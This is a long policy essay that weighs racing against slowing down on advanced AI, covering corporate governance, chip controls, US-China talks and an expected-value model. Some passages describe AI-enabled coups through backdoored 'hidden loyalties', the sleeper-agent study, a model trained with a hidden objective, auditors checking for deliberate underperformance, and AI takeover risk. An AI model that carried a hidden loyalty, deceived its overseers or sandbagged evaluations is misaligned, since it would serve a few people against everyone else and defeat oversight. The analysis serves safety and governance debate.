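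Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* how AI could remove this limit. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also discussed the report in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The report identifies three ways AI could help a small group take over.

AI could replace the people who might refuse a leader's orders. If AI systems fly the drones, analyze the intelligence and run the ministries, and they obey whoever is in charge, a leader needs far fewer people willing to cooperate. Protest would also become harder, because AI surveillance could help the authorities predict unrest and stop it early.

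Someone could also give an AI system a hidden loyalty. The system would behave normally in tests and in daily use, but would serve one person when it mattered. An insider could plant such a loyalty during training, and if AI then built the next generation of AI, the loyalty could pass to the new systems. Some of this is already possible. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. This behaviour is much simpler than helping with a coup, but standard safety training did not remove it.

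The third route is exclusive access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model. They could use it for strategy, hacking or persuasion that no one outside the group could match, and no one else would see their requests.

A large lead makes all three routes easier, and so does secrecy.

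| Route to power | What a large lead adds | What secrecy adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people who could refuse | Opponents have no comparable AI to help them resist | Legislators can't restrict systems they don't know about |
| Hidden loyalties | Armed forces and ministries have only one supplier worth using, and other developers' AI may be too weak to find the loyalty | Fewer people see the training data and could notice tampering |
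| Exclusive access | The group has more time and a bigger advantage | Outsiders don't know what the system can do or who is using it |

A coup using a robot army is probably the furthest away, because it needs factories as well as capable software, while hidden loyalties and exclusive access need only software. Nobody has yet carried out a coup in any of these ways, so any probability would be a guess.

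A single American company's typical lead of about seven weeks gives it little time to take over a country. But if AI made research ten times faster, seven weeks would produce roughly 16 months of progress at today's speed. Merging the leading companies into a national project would also end the domestic rivalry that now limits each of them. The best AI that Americans could freely use outside the project might then be an open-weight model about four months behind. The Manhattan-style programme that some people want in order to beat China would therefore make a coup at home easier.

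Using a lead for safety work raises a similar problem. A company that keeps a model internal for four months of testing also gives its own staff four months of exclusive use. The company can reduce the danger by recording what staff ask the model to do and letting outsiders see those records. Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several institutions, so that no single group has exclusive access to them.

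### The 2017 dispute over OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Google from controlling AGI, but they soon worried that one of their own, Elon Musk, might control it. In 2017 they agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power. Musk wanted most of the shares, the job of chief executive and initial control of the board, according to OpenAI (2024), which published the founders' emails while he was suing it.

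That July, Musk had forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. So competition with China was already part of the argument for changing who controlled OpenAI.

On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the planned structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but they had seen during the negotiations how much control mattered to him. They feared he would keep that control as the company got closer to AGI. They also noted that Musk was afraid Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it was a bad idea to respond with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

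Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. A week earlier he had written that his initial control would "change quickly", and that he wanted about 25% of the influence on a board of 16. Brockman and Sutskever also had doubts about Altman. They asked Altman, who later became chief executive, why the title mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish, though ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same warning from the court case. In a court filing, part of which appears in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk accuses his co-founders of secretly having other plans. Whatever their motives, the co-founders had seen that a group racing to stop one person from controlling AGI could give that control to someone else. They also thought the control would be hard to take back,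 because a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual who threatened to leave.

### What Anthropic's trust can stop

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Part of the answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members own no Anthropic stock. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors and that the founders effectively choose the other three.

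The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to act through the directors it appoints. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says in DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. In a serious dispute, then, the trust might be sure of only three seats, as many as the founders. Fried calls the trust "watered down" but does not think the changes fundamentally alter how the company is governed.

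The seven founders also share a special class of stock with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each has another 1.6% through ordinary shares, for a combined total of about 61%. Outside investors therefore have little chance of forcing the company to move faster. They would still find it hard to gain control after the founders' special votes lapse. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that shareholders would then need 85% of the ordinary shares to take back the trust's seats.

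The trust has less protection from the founders. All seven, together with a majority of shareholder votes, can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees over a decision such as whether to delay a model for more tests. Employees would have a lot of money at stake, since NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 staff at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each.

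Anthropic's trust and founders agreed on limiting access to Mythos in April. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that their agreement helped them hold the model back, but that they also felt they were leading at the time. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the trust would do if the founders wanted to release a model because a rival was catching up.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. The status protects directors who want to be careful, but it does little to force careless ones to change, because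 under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. A member of the public who thinks Anthropic is endangering everyone cannot sue on that basis.

The trust could replace directors who wanted to cut safety tests, or support a chief executive who wanted to delay a release. It would be much less useful against a few insiders who misused an internal model, because the trustees could act only if somebody told them about it.

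### What OpenAI's foundation can stop

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. We don't know whether the directors were right to fire him, but a board can't do much with its legal powers if the staff are ready to leave with the chief executive.

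Since the restructuring of October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, which is a more direct power than Anthropic's trust has. However, the Foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares, so stopping a profitable model would leave it less money for its charitable work. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. They might know more about the company because of this, but they would be checking decisions they had helped to make.

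The committee could block Altman from releasing a dangerous model if it found out in time. It would have more trouble controlling a model used only inside the company, because the people using it might not need anyone's approval.

### Evaluators, the White House and the courts

Outside evaluators are better placed to notice misuse inside a company if they have enough access. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Evaluators looking for a hidden loyalty would need similar access to the training process and records of what insiders ask the model to do.

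The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could provide this. They can't stop a training run, but they can tell people who can. For example, according to Times Leader's *Anthropic's IPO launch filled with contradictions*, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Outsiders could not have measured that from public models. But the companies can ask the evaluators to leave unless a law prevents it.

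The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, so it does not supply that law. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord may make misuse by employees easier to catch, and a company that dismissed its auditor would attract attention. But the accord does little to restrain a president, since Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it.

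The federal government can also test new models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release, but NPR notes that developers submit them voluntarily here too. The government has more influence as a customer, which it has used to demand fewer limits, as when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A California judge ruled in August that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation in September, The Business Times reports.

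When Anthropic refused, it acted rather like an officer who rejects an order, and the courts gave it partial protection. But the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, so one company's refusal was not enough. Competition makes it harder for any one company to seize power, but easier for a government to find a company that will agree. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would solve that problem, as long as the government obeyed it. Military AI that refused illegal orders, which Davidson and his co-authors recommend, would be a further safeguard.

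### Early access and the money

The developer chooses who benefits first from a lead. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview in April and still restricts access to it. The public had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards. Mythos's hacking abilities gave Anthropic a good reason to limit access, but for about two months a private company decided which organisations could use such a model to repair their software. American defence and intelligence agencies can also use Claude models through the contractor Palantir.

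Anthropic's customers paid it $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. According to The Business Times, it has promised to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power. So a large share of its income goes to companies that supply chips and data centres, and its owners are counting mainly on future profits.

Those owners are already rich on paper. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and NPR values each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that the company expected to sell ordinary investors up to 20% of the shares on offer. Those shares were only about 6% of the company, so ordinary investors could buy little more than 1% of it.

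But the owners of a technology don't usually keep most of its value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely because competitors copied the innovations and drove prices down. If AI follows this pattern, hundreds of millions of users will gain far more than Anthropic's shareholders, and a narrow lead will help them by keeping prices low.

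But AI might not follow it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that companies at the frontier could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing enormous numbers of patents or by shaping regulation in their favour. If AI replaced most workers, cheap AI services would also be poor compensation for their lost wages.

### What other countries can expect

People outside the leading country can't vote for its government, which collects much of the tax on the profits from AI. They might still get good AI cheaply, or they might have to wait. The COVID-19 vaccines are a discouraging precedent. At the end of 2021, about a year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in rich countries had. Unlike vaccines, AI models can be copied at almost no cost, but running them takes chips and electricity that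 poor countries lack.

Competition also helps here. Chinese open-weight models let a hospital in Kenya or a ministry in Brazil run fairly strong AI without permission from the US government or American AI companies. If the United States were two years ahead, those countries would depend more on American companies and export policy.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, in which AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The share would rise with the company's profits as a fraction of world output, which is now about $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company owed nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits from there up to 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. A company that made $2.4 trillion in a year would then owe about $251 billion:

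- nothing on the first $120 billion
- $10.8 billion on the next $1,080 billion
- $240 billion on the last $1,200 billion

Companies should find this promise fairly easy to make now, because none of them knows whether it will ever have to pay. The promise also makes losing less painful, which would reduce the pressure to race. However, a company could avoid payment by reinvesting its profits or moving them to a subsidiary, and one powerful enough to ignore governments could also ignore the clause. Even if the company paid, the recipients would have no say in how it used its AI.

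Anthropic has promised something smaller but more immediate. According to ABC News, the company will put 5% or more of its shares into a fund for the public good, and the seven founders plan to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's first-day value, the 5% would be worth about $88 billion. The founders' gifts would come to at least $112 billion if each stake is worth $20 billion. Both sums are very large for charity, but the founders' personal promises would not bind a future company or a new owner, and other countries have no right to a share.

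### Whether the public wants a race

Pollsters asked Americans directly about the speed of AI development in two 2025 surveys. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a foundation that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. About 80% preferred keeping the rules and 9% preferred speed.

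In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The two answers are compatible, because a person can want to stay ahead without wanting to race. But when Gallup asked about speed, it did not ask people to suppose that keeping the rules would let China take the lead. Support for the rules might have been lower if it had.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn about superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at every kind of task. In the survey, 64% said developers should not build it until they can prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The Gallup figures are better evidence, because the institute has an interest in this result and "until proven safe" is easy to agree with.

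Both surveys predate the AI hacking incidents and the pauses of 2026. They also cover only Americans, although people everywhere would have to live with the result. Still, a government can't assume that its own citizens have asked it to race on their behalf.

### When someone else is first

An authoritarian government with the best AI could concentrate power even more than a democratic one could. The Chinese Communist Party already controls the army, the courts and the press, and Chinese companies have much less freedom than Anthropic to refuse an official demand and sue over the consequences. One of the few remaining checks on the Party is its dependence on human soldiers, police and officials, and AI could end that dependence. Anyone who expects advanced AI soon has good reason to prefer that it appear first in a country with elections and independent courts.

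The case for preferring an American victory depends on the country's checks on power still working. A president who put AI development into one secret project, or punished companies for refusing to help with domestic surveillance, would weaken those checks in the name of protecting democracy. The United States could then win the race without much of what made its victory preferable.

Giving everyone the strongest AI would prevent one group from having exclusive access, but it would be unsafe because criminals and terrorists would also get dangerous capabilities, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. A better compromise is to give access to a limited number of institutions that can check each other, such as several developers, legislators, courts and independent auditors. Someone would still have to choose the institutions, and making that choice would give them power.

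Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about six million preventable deaths. Amodei has suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. If he is even roughly right, a slowdown would do great harm by delaying treatments. The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay to one training run sets progress back by two or three days. If medicine were set back by the same amount, about 40,000 more people would die at that rate.

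A delay would probably do less harm than that. Clinical trials take years however a drug is designed, and specialised systems can keep improving while developers slow work on the most general ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, yet it can't hack a company or write its own successor. The lives at stake are a reason to develop medical AI quickly, but they have little to do with which country is first, because a cancer drug discovered in Shanghai would work just as well in Chicago.

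## Compare racing with the other courses open to a leader

A leader that refuses to race can still build AI. It can slow down alone, slow down with its domestic rivals, hold foreign rivals back to gain time, or negotiate limits with them. Premise 6 of the racing argument is that none of these works as well as racing.

### Slowing down alone

A company can slow down immediately, without a new law or anyone else's consent. Slowing down makes AI safer only if the company stays close enough to the frontier to have strong models to study and uses the extra time well.

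Anthropic's six-week training delay is the best current example. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company has already moved dozens of people to safety work and will move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capability research. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, though that number doesn't show how serious they were.

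Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plans. The releases show how quickly the frontier moves while one company waits, although Google wasn't exploiting the delay, which Anthropic announced only on 30 November.

The median leader is at most seven weeks ahead. If it stops completely, the frontier stands still for no longer than that before the next company passes it. If a company in second place stops, the frontier keeps moving at the same pace, unless the leader slows down because it faces less competition.

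So a company that slows down alone can make its own models safer but can't do much about anyone else's. The slowdown fails if the company falls too far behind to have influence, which would show in its test scores. It also fails if the company abandons its caution, and what it does when the delay ends would reveal that. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and says the delay will continue past January if he isn't satisfied with the progress. If training starts on time and Anthropic can't point to anything it improved, the delay will have achieved little.

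A company doesn't give up much by delaying six weeks instead of racing. Racing might keep it in first place a few weeks longer, but that extra time is worth a safety risk only if the company can do something decisive with it.

### A slowdown by every company in one country

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and several companies' co-founders and chief scientists, according to The AI Daily Brief. The Institute for Progress (IFP) identifies three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good way to handle the danger. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

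Critics accused them of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, of being naive about China, and of asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last charge is unfair to an engineer at one company, who can't stop the others. It is a stronger charge against the chief executives, who could try to agree with each other to slow down.

But such an agreement might be illegal. In September Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Since 1890 American antitrust law has banned agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce is a standard example. A good motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because it thought cheap engineering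 could endanger the public. The Court held that believing competition is dangerous is no defence, and that anyone who wants an exception should ask Congress.

This suspicion is well founded. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. AI companies can probably share safety tests without much legal risk, but an agreement to delay training needs a law to support it. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 90 days, the companies wouldn't need an agreement among themselves.

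In November Amodei outlined five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

1. *Risk assessments.* Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. *Testing and audits.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangerous abilities, and regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.
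3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to accept them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* The law would impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days on much stronger new models, and an agency could extend it.
5. *Pacing.* Regulators would block models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match.

Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be, and the fifth principle can't slow anyone down until somebody sets them. Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, but wants it to be longer.

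Freedom Bunker quotes a start-up founder, Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check and that companies with large legal teams would write the rules. The exemption for smaller companies partly answers the objection about legal teams. The objection about regulators is more serious, because an administration that has already punished Anthropic for refusing a demand could also punish companies by blocking their models. Lifland accepts that decisions to block models will be contentious, but still prefers them to letting companies judge their own risks.

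### Limiting computing power or capability

Amodei wants regulators to set limits on capability, while Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. An auditor can check how a company uses its chips, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four rules, listed roughly in the order the government would introduce them. The government would choose either the second or the third, but not both.

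| Rule | What a company would have to do | How it might get round the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its computing power to serve outside customers | Stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares | Use 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes | Get a customer to generate training data for it |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Dispute what counts as AI research |
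| Risk limit | Keep its estimated risk of an existential disaster below, say, 1% a month | Press the assessors for lower estimates |

The minimum shares leave 5% of a company's computing power for making its models more capable. AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5%, bringing the total to 10%. If companies in both countries now spend 60% on capabilities, American companies would be left with a sixth of the computing power they now use for that work, and their 16-fold advantage over China would shrink to about 2.7-fold. At 3¼ months per doubling, their lead would be 4.6 months before any copying, compared with 13 now. The lead would take time to shrink, so the rule could work for a while inside one country. To keep the rule in place for years, the United States would need an agreement with China or much tighter chip controls.

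The risk limit looks more precise than it is, because nobody can yet measure such risks to within a percentage point. In the group's example, full-speed development brings a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and the limit is meant to reduce this to about 40% by allowing three companies a risk of roughly 1% a month each. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. But the group assumes that the dangerous period would last 18 months even at full speed, so a real slowdown would need a lower limit.

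If a domestic law fails to slow AI progress, the clearest sign will be that the best score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising at its recent rate of 14 points a year. Public scores would miss models that companies keep internal, so AI Futures Project wants auditors to test those too, and to check whether companies are training them to underperform.

### Holding rivals back

When DeepSeek came close to American models in early 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made chip controls even more important. He now also wants them so that American companies can slow down. Besides the measures on chips and distillation that Anthropic proposed in May, he supports limits on chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

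Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei backs. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location.

This approach works only if the controls slow China down faster than Chinese chipmakers catch up. It also needs help from allies, since Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the chipmaking equipment. On the earlier estimates, perfect enforcement would extend the American lead from 6.5 months to nearly 16. Computing power alone would give the United States a lead of about 13 months if nobody in China could distil American models, and cutting off rented and smuggled chips would add about 2.8. If real enforcement achieved half of the total gain, the lead would be about 11 months.

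For the extra months to make AI safer, the leader also has to spend them on safety work, and chip controls don't require that. In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That argument for keeping the lead makes it harder to give up some of it for safety. IFP wants a longer lead to allow more time to manage the risks of automated AI research, but it doesn't ask the government to commit to slowing down.

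If Chinese models keep up despite chip controls, the policy's failure will be obvious. Failure will be harder to notice if the gap widens while American companies develop AI as fast as ever, because the wider gap would look like success. The United States would then have a weaker rival but still face all the risks of developing AI quickly. A law that both tightened chip controls and limited the pace of American development, as Amodei wants, would guard against this.

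### An agreement with China

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. Lifland now recommends that the United States move first:

1. It pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate a shared slowdown.
3. It resumes only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens. It then goes as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

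The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried something similar in late 1958, when they stopped nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. So a pause during talks can collapse without ruining the chance of a deal. But those talks took almost five years, and with a lead of about seven months, the United States would have to judge much sooner whether China was negotiating or stalling.

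Lifland gives two models for the deal, *AI 2040* and a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Countries would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to check, but people could keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

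Neither side would sign without some way to catch the other cheating. IFP describes four methods:

- *Metering.* Devices in a data centre record its power use and other signals, which can suggest what kind of work the chips are doing.
- *Secure chips.* Mechanisms inside the chips help to confirm claims about their use without exposing private data.
- *Spot checks.* Inspectors' equipment automatically repeats a small part of the work to see whether the result matches.
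- *AI inspectors.* A trusted AI system examines secret information, reports only whether the other side has broken the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of these is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. They also don't help with undeclared data centres, so intelligence agencies would have to look for those.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect for a pact between two countries to work. In the standard case for racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. Suppose two countries sign a pact, and both go back to racing if one catches the other cheating in time. Cheating is then worth 4 if it stays secret and 2 if it doesn't, so keeping the pact is worth more on average whenever the chance of getting caught is above one half. The numbers only show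 which outcomes a country prefers, so one half isn't a real threshold. Inspectors would still have to catch a cheat before it gained a decisive lead, which leaves them little time if AI is improving itself.

With today's methods, a full stop is easier to verify than a slowdown, because inspectors can tell whether a data centre is switched off much more easily than whether it is running permitted work. IFP says that a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, and warns that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. This complicates Amodei's view that pacing is feasible and pausing isn't. He may be right domestically, but rivals who don't trust each other may find it easier to agree on a pause, even though it is stricter.

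A treaty would fail if one side ran a secret project, or if better methods let a small, undeclared group of chips train a dangerous model. Warning signs would be missing chips, unexplained electricity use, and leading researchers who stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

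### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Super intelligence is Trump's name for AI, so the American title doesn't mean the talks are specifically about superintelligence.

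Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

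The governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but have not agreed to limit how fast either develops AI. Bessent described no way to check the military promise. IFP wants the governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare verification. Comparing test results or trying out inspections at one small data centre would be a sign of progress. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

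### When chip controls get in the way

The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The ministry could also reinstate its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, whose suspension was due to expire later that month. A dispute like this uses up the goodwill and attention that an AI agreement needs.

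It could also make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors have to know where the chips are, and China is unlikely to declare smuggled ones. If the controls push China to make its own chips, American companies will have no sales records to help count them.

However, the controls also give the United States something to offer. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China needs to stop the spiral of new restrictions. For example, Washington could sell more chips to Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors. Amodei wants an agreement while "holding the line" on export controls. China would still gain from a slower American rival, but it would have less reason to sign with the controls fixed than if Washington were willing to negotiate over them.

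### Whether a pause is feasible

Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, but his reasons (authoritarian rivals, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely) mainly concern whether it is desirable. On feasibility, AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, and IFP agrees that domestic enforcement may not need new technology.

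Political opposition is a real obstacle to Amodei's own plan too. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But some in Congress want to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

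Amodei's argument is stronger if he means an American pause that lasts for years while China keeps going, because the United States would lose its lead. Lifland's plan allows for this, since the United States would resume if China insisted on racing. The two disagree more about what to try first and how small the risk can get without China's cooperation.

IFP would rather prepare than slow down now. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have at least $84 million a year and to draw up thresholds at which companies should shift resources from automated AI research to safety work or to putting existing AI to use. IFP thinks AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Its recommendations would cost little if the danger turned out to be small, so people who disagree about a pause can support them.

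But preparation helps only if somebody acts on it in time. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR predicts that 99% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. If the companies are right, governments have about two years at most to set the thresholds, build the verification tools and negotiate with China.

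## Add up the case with numbers

Even governments that expect an agreement in two years have to decide how fast to develop AI until then. Combining the premises of the racing argument in one calculation shows what someone has to believe for racing to be the better choice.

Score a good outcome under our control as 1 and a loss of control as 0. As before, "we" means whoever is making the argument. The calculation has three inputs:

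- *w* is the chance that we build advanced AI first.
- *c* is the chance that we then lose control of it.
- *q* is the worth of the rival getting there first, including the rival's own risk of losing control.

The expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their chances, is:

w(1 − c) + (1 − w)q

The formula assumes premise 1, that either we or the rival will build advanced AI. Premises 2 and 3 are about q, which is high if the country in second place can still run its own affairs or if the rival would use AI about as well as we would. Premises 4 and 5 are about how much racing changes w and c, and premise 6 is about which alternatives we compare with racing.

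For example, suppose the rival has a 40% chance of losing control, and its success would be half as good as ours. Then q is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

### A worked example

Suppose racing gives us a 90% chance of being first and, if we are first, a 20% chance of losing control. Restraint would lower those chances to 70% and 13%. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

- Racing: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1q = 0.72 + 0.1q
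- Restraint: 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3q = 0.609 + 0.3q

Racing is worth more than restraint when q is below about 0.56, and less when q is above that. In the example, where q is 0.3, racing is worth 0.75 and restraint about 0.70.

Now suppose restraint uses up less of the lead, so that we still have an 85% chance of being first. The value of restraint becomes 0.7395 + 0.15q, which is higher than the value of racing for every q from 0 to 1.

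The answer changes because racing lets us win in some cases where we would otherwise lose, but adds danger in the cases where we would have won anyway. If restraint leaves us a 70% chance of winning, racing adds 20 percentage points, and each of those extra wins is worth 0.8 − q more than losing. The added danger subtracts 0.7 × 0.07, or 0.049. If restraint leaves us an 85% chance, racing adds only 5 points, which is worth at most 0.04, and the added danger subtracts about 0.06.

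Someone could still object that q should be negative because a permanent world dictatorship would be worse than losing control. If q were below −0.39, racing would be better even in the 85% case. But most people who want to race also say they want to avoid a catastrophe, and to make this argument they would have to defend the view that a rival's victory is much worse than a catastrophe.

Moderate limits on American computing power would probably shrink the lead over China without ending it, so 85% seems at least as reasonable as 70% for a slowdown of a few months. A slowdown lasting years while China kept going could shrink the lead much more.

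### Which input matters most

In the example where q is 0.3 and restraint leaves us a 70% chance of being first, racing is ahead of restraint by about 0.05. The table shows how much each input alone would have to change to make the two equal.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the two are equal | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing control if we race | 20% | 26% | 6 |
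| Risk of losing control if we hold back | 13% | 6% | 7 |
| Chance of being first if we hold back | 70% | 79% | 9 |
| Worth of the rival's victory | 0.30 | 0.56 | 26 |

The result is most sensitive to the risk of losing control and least sensitive to q, although people who want to race talk mostly about how bad the rival would be. But q still matters, because reasonable people could disagree about it by far more than 26 points.

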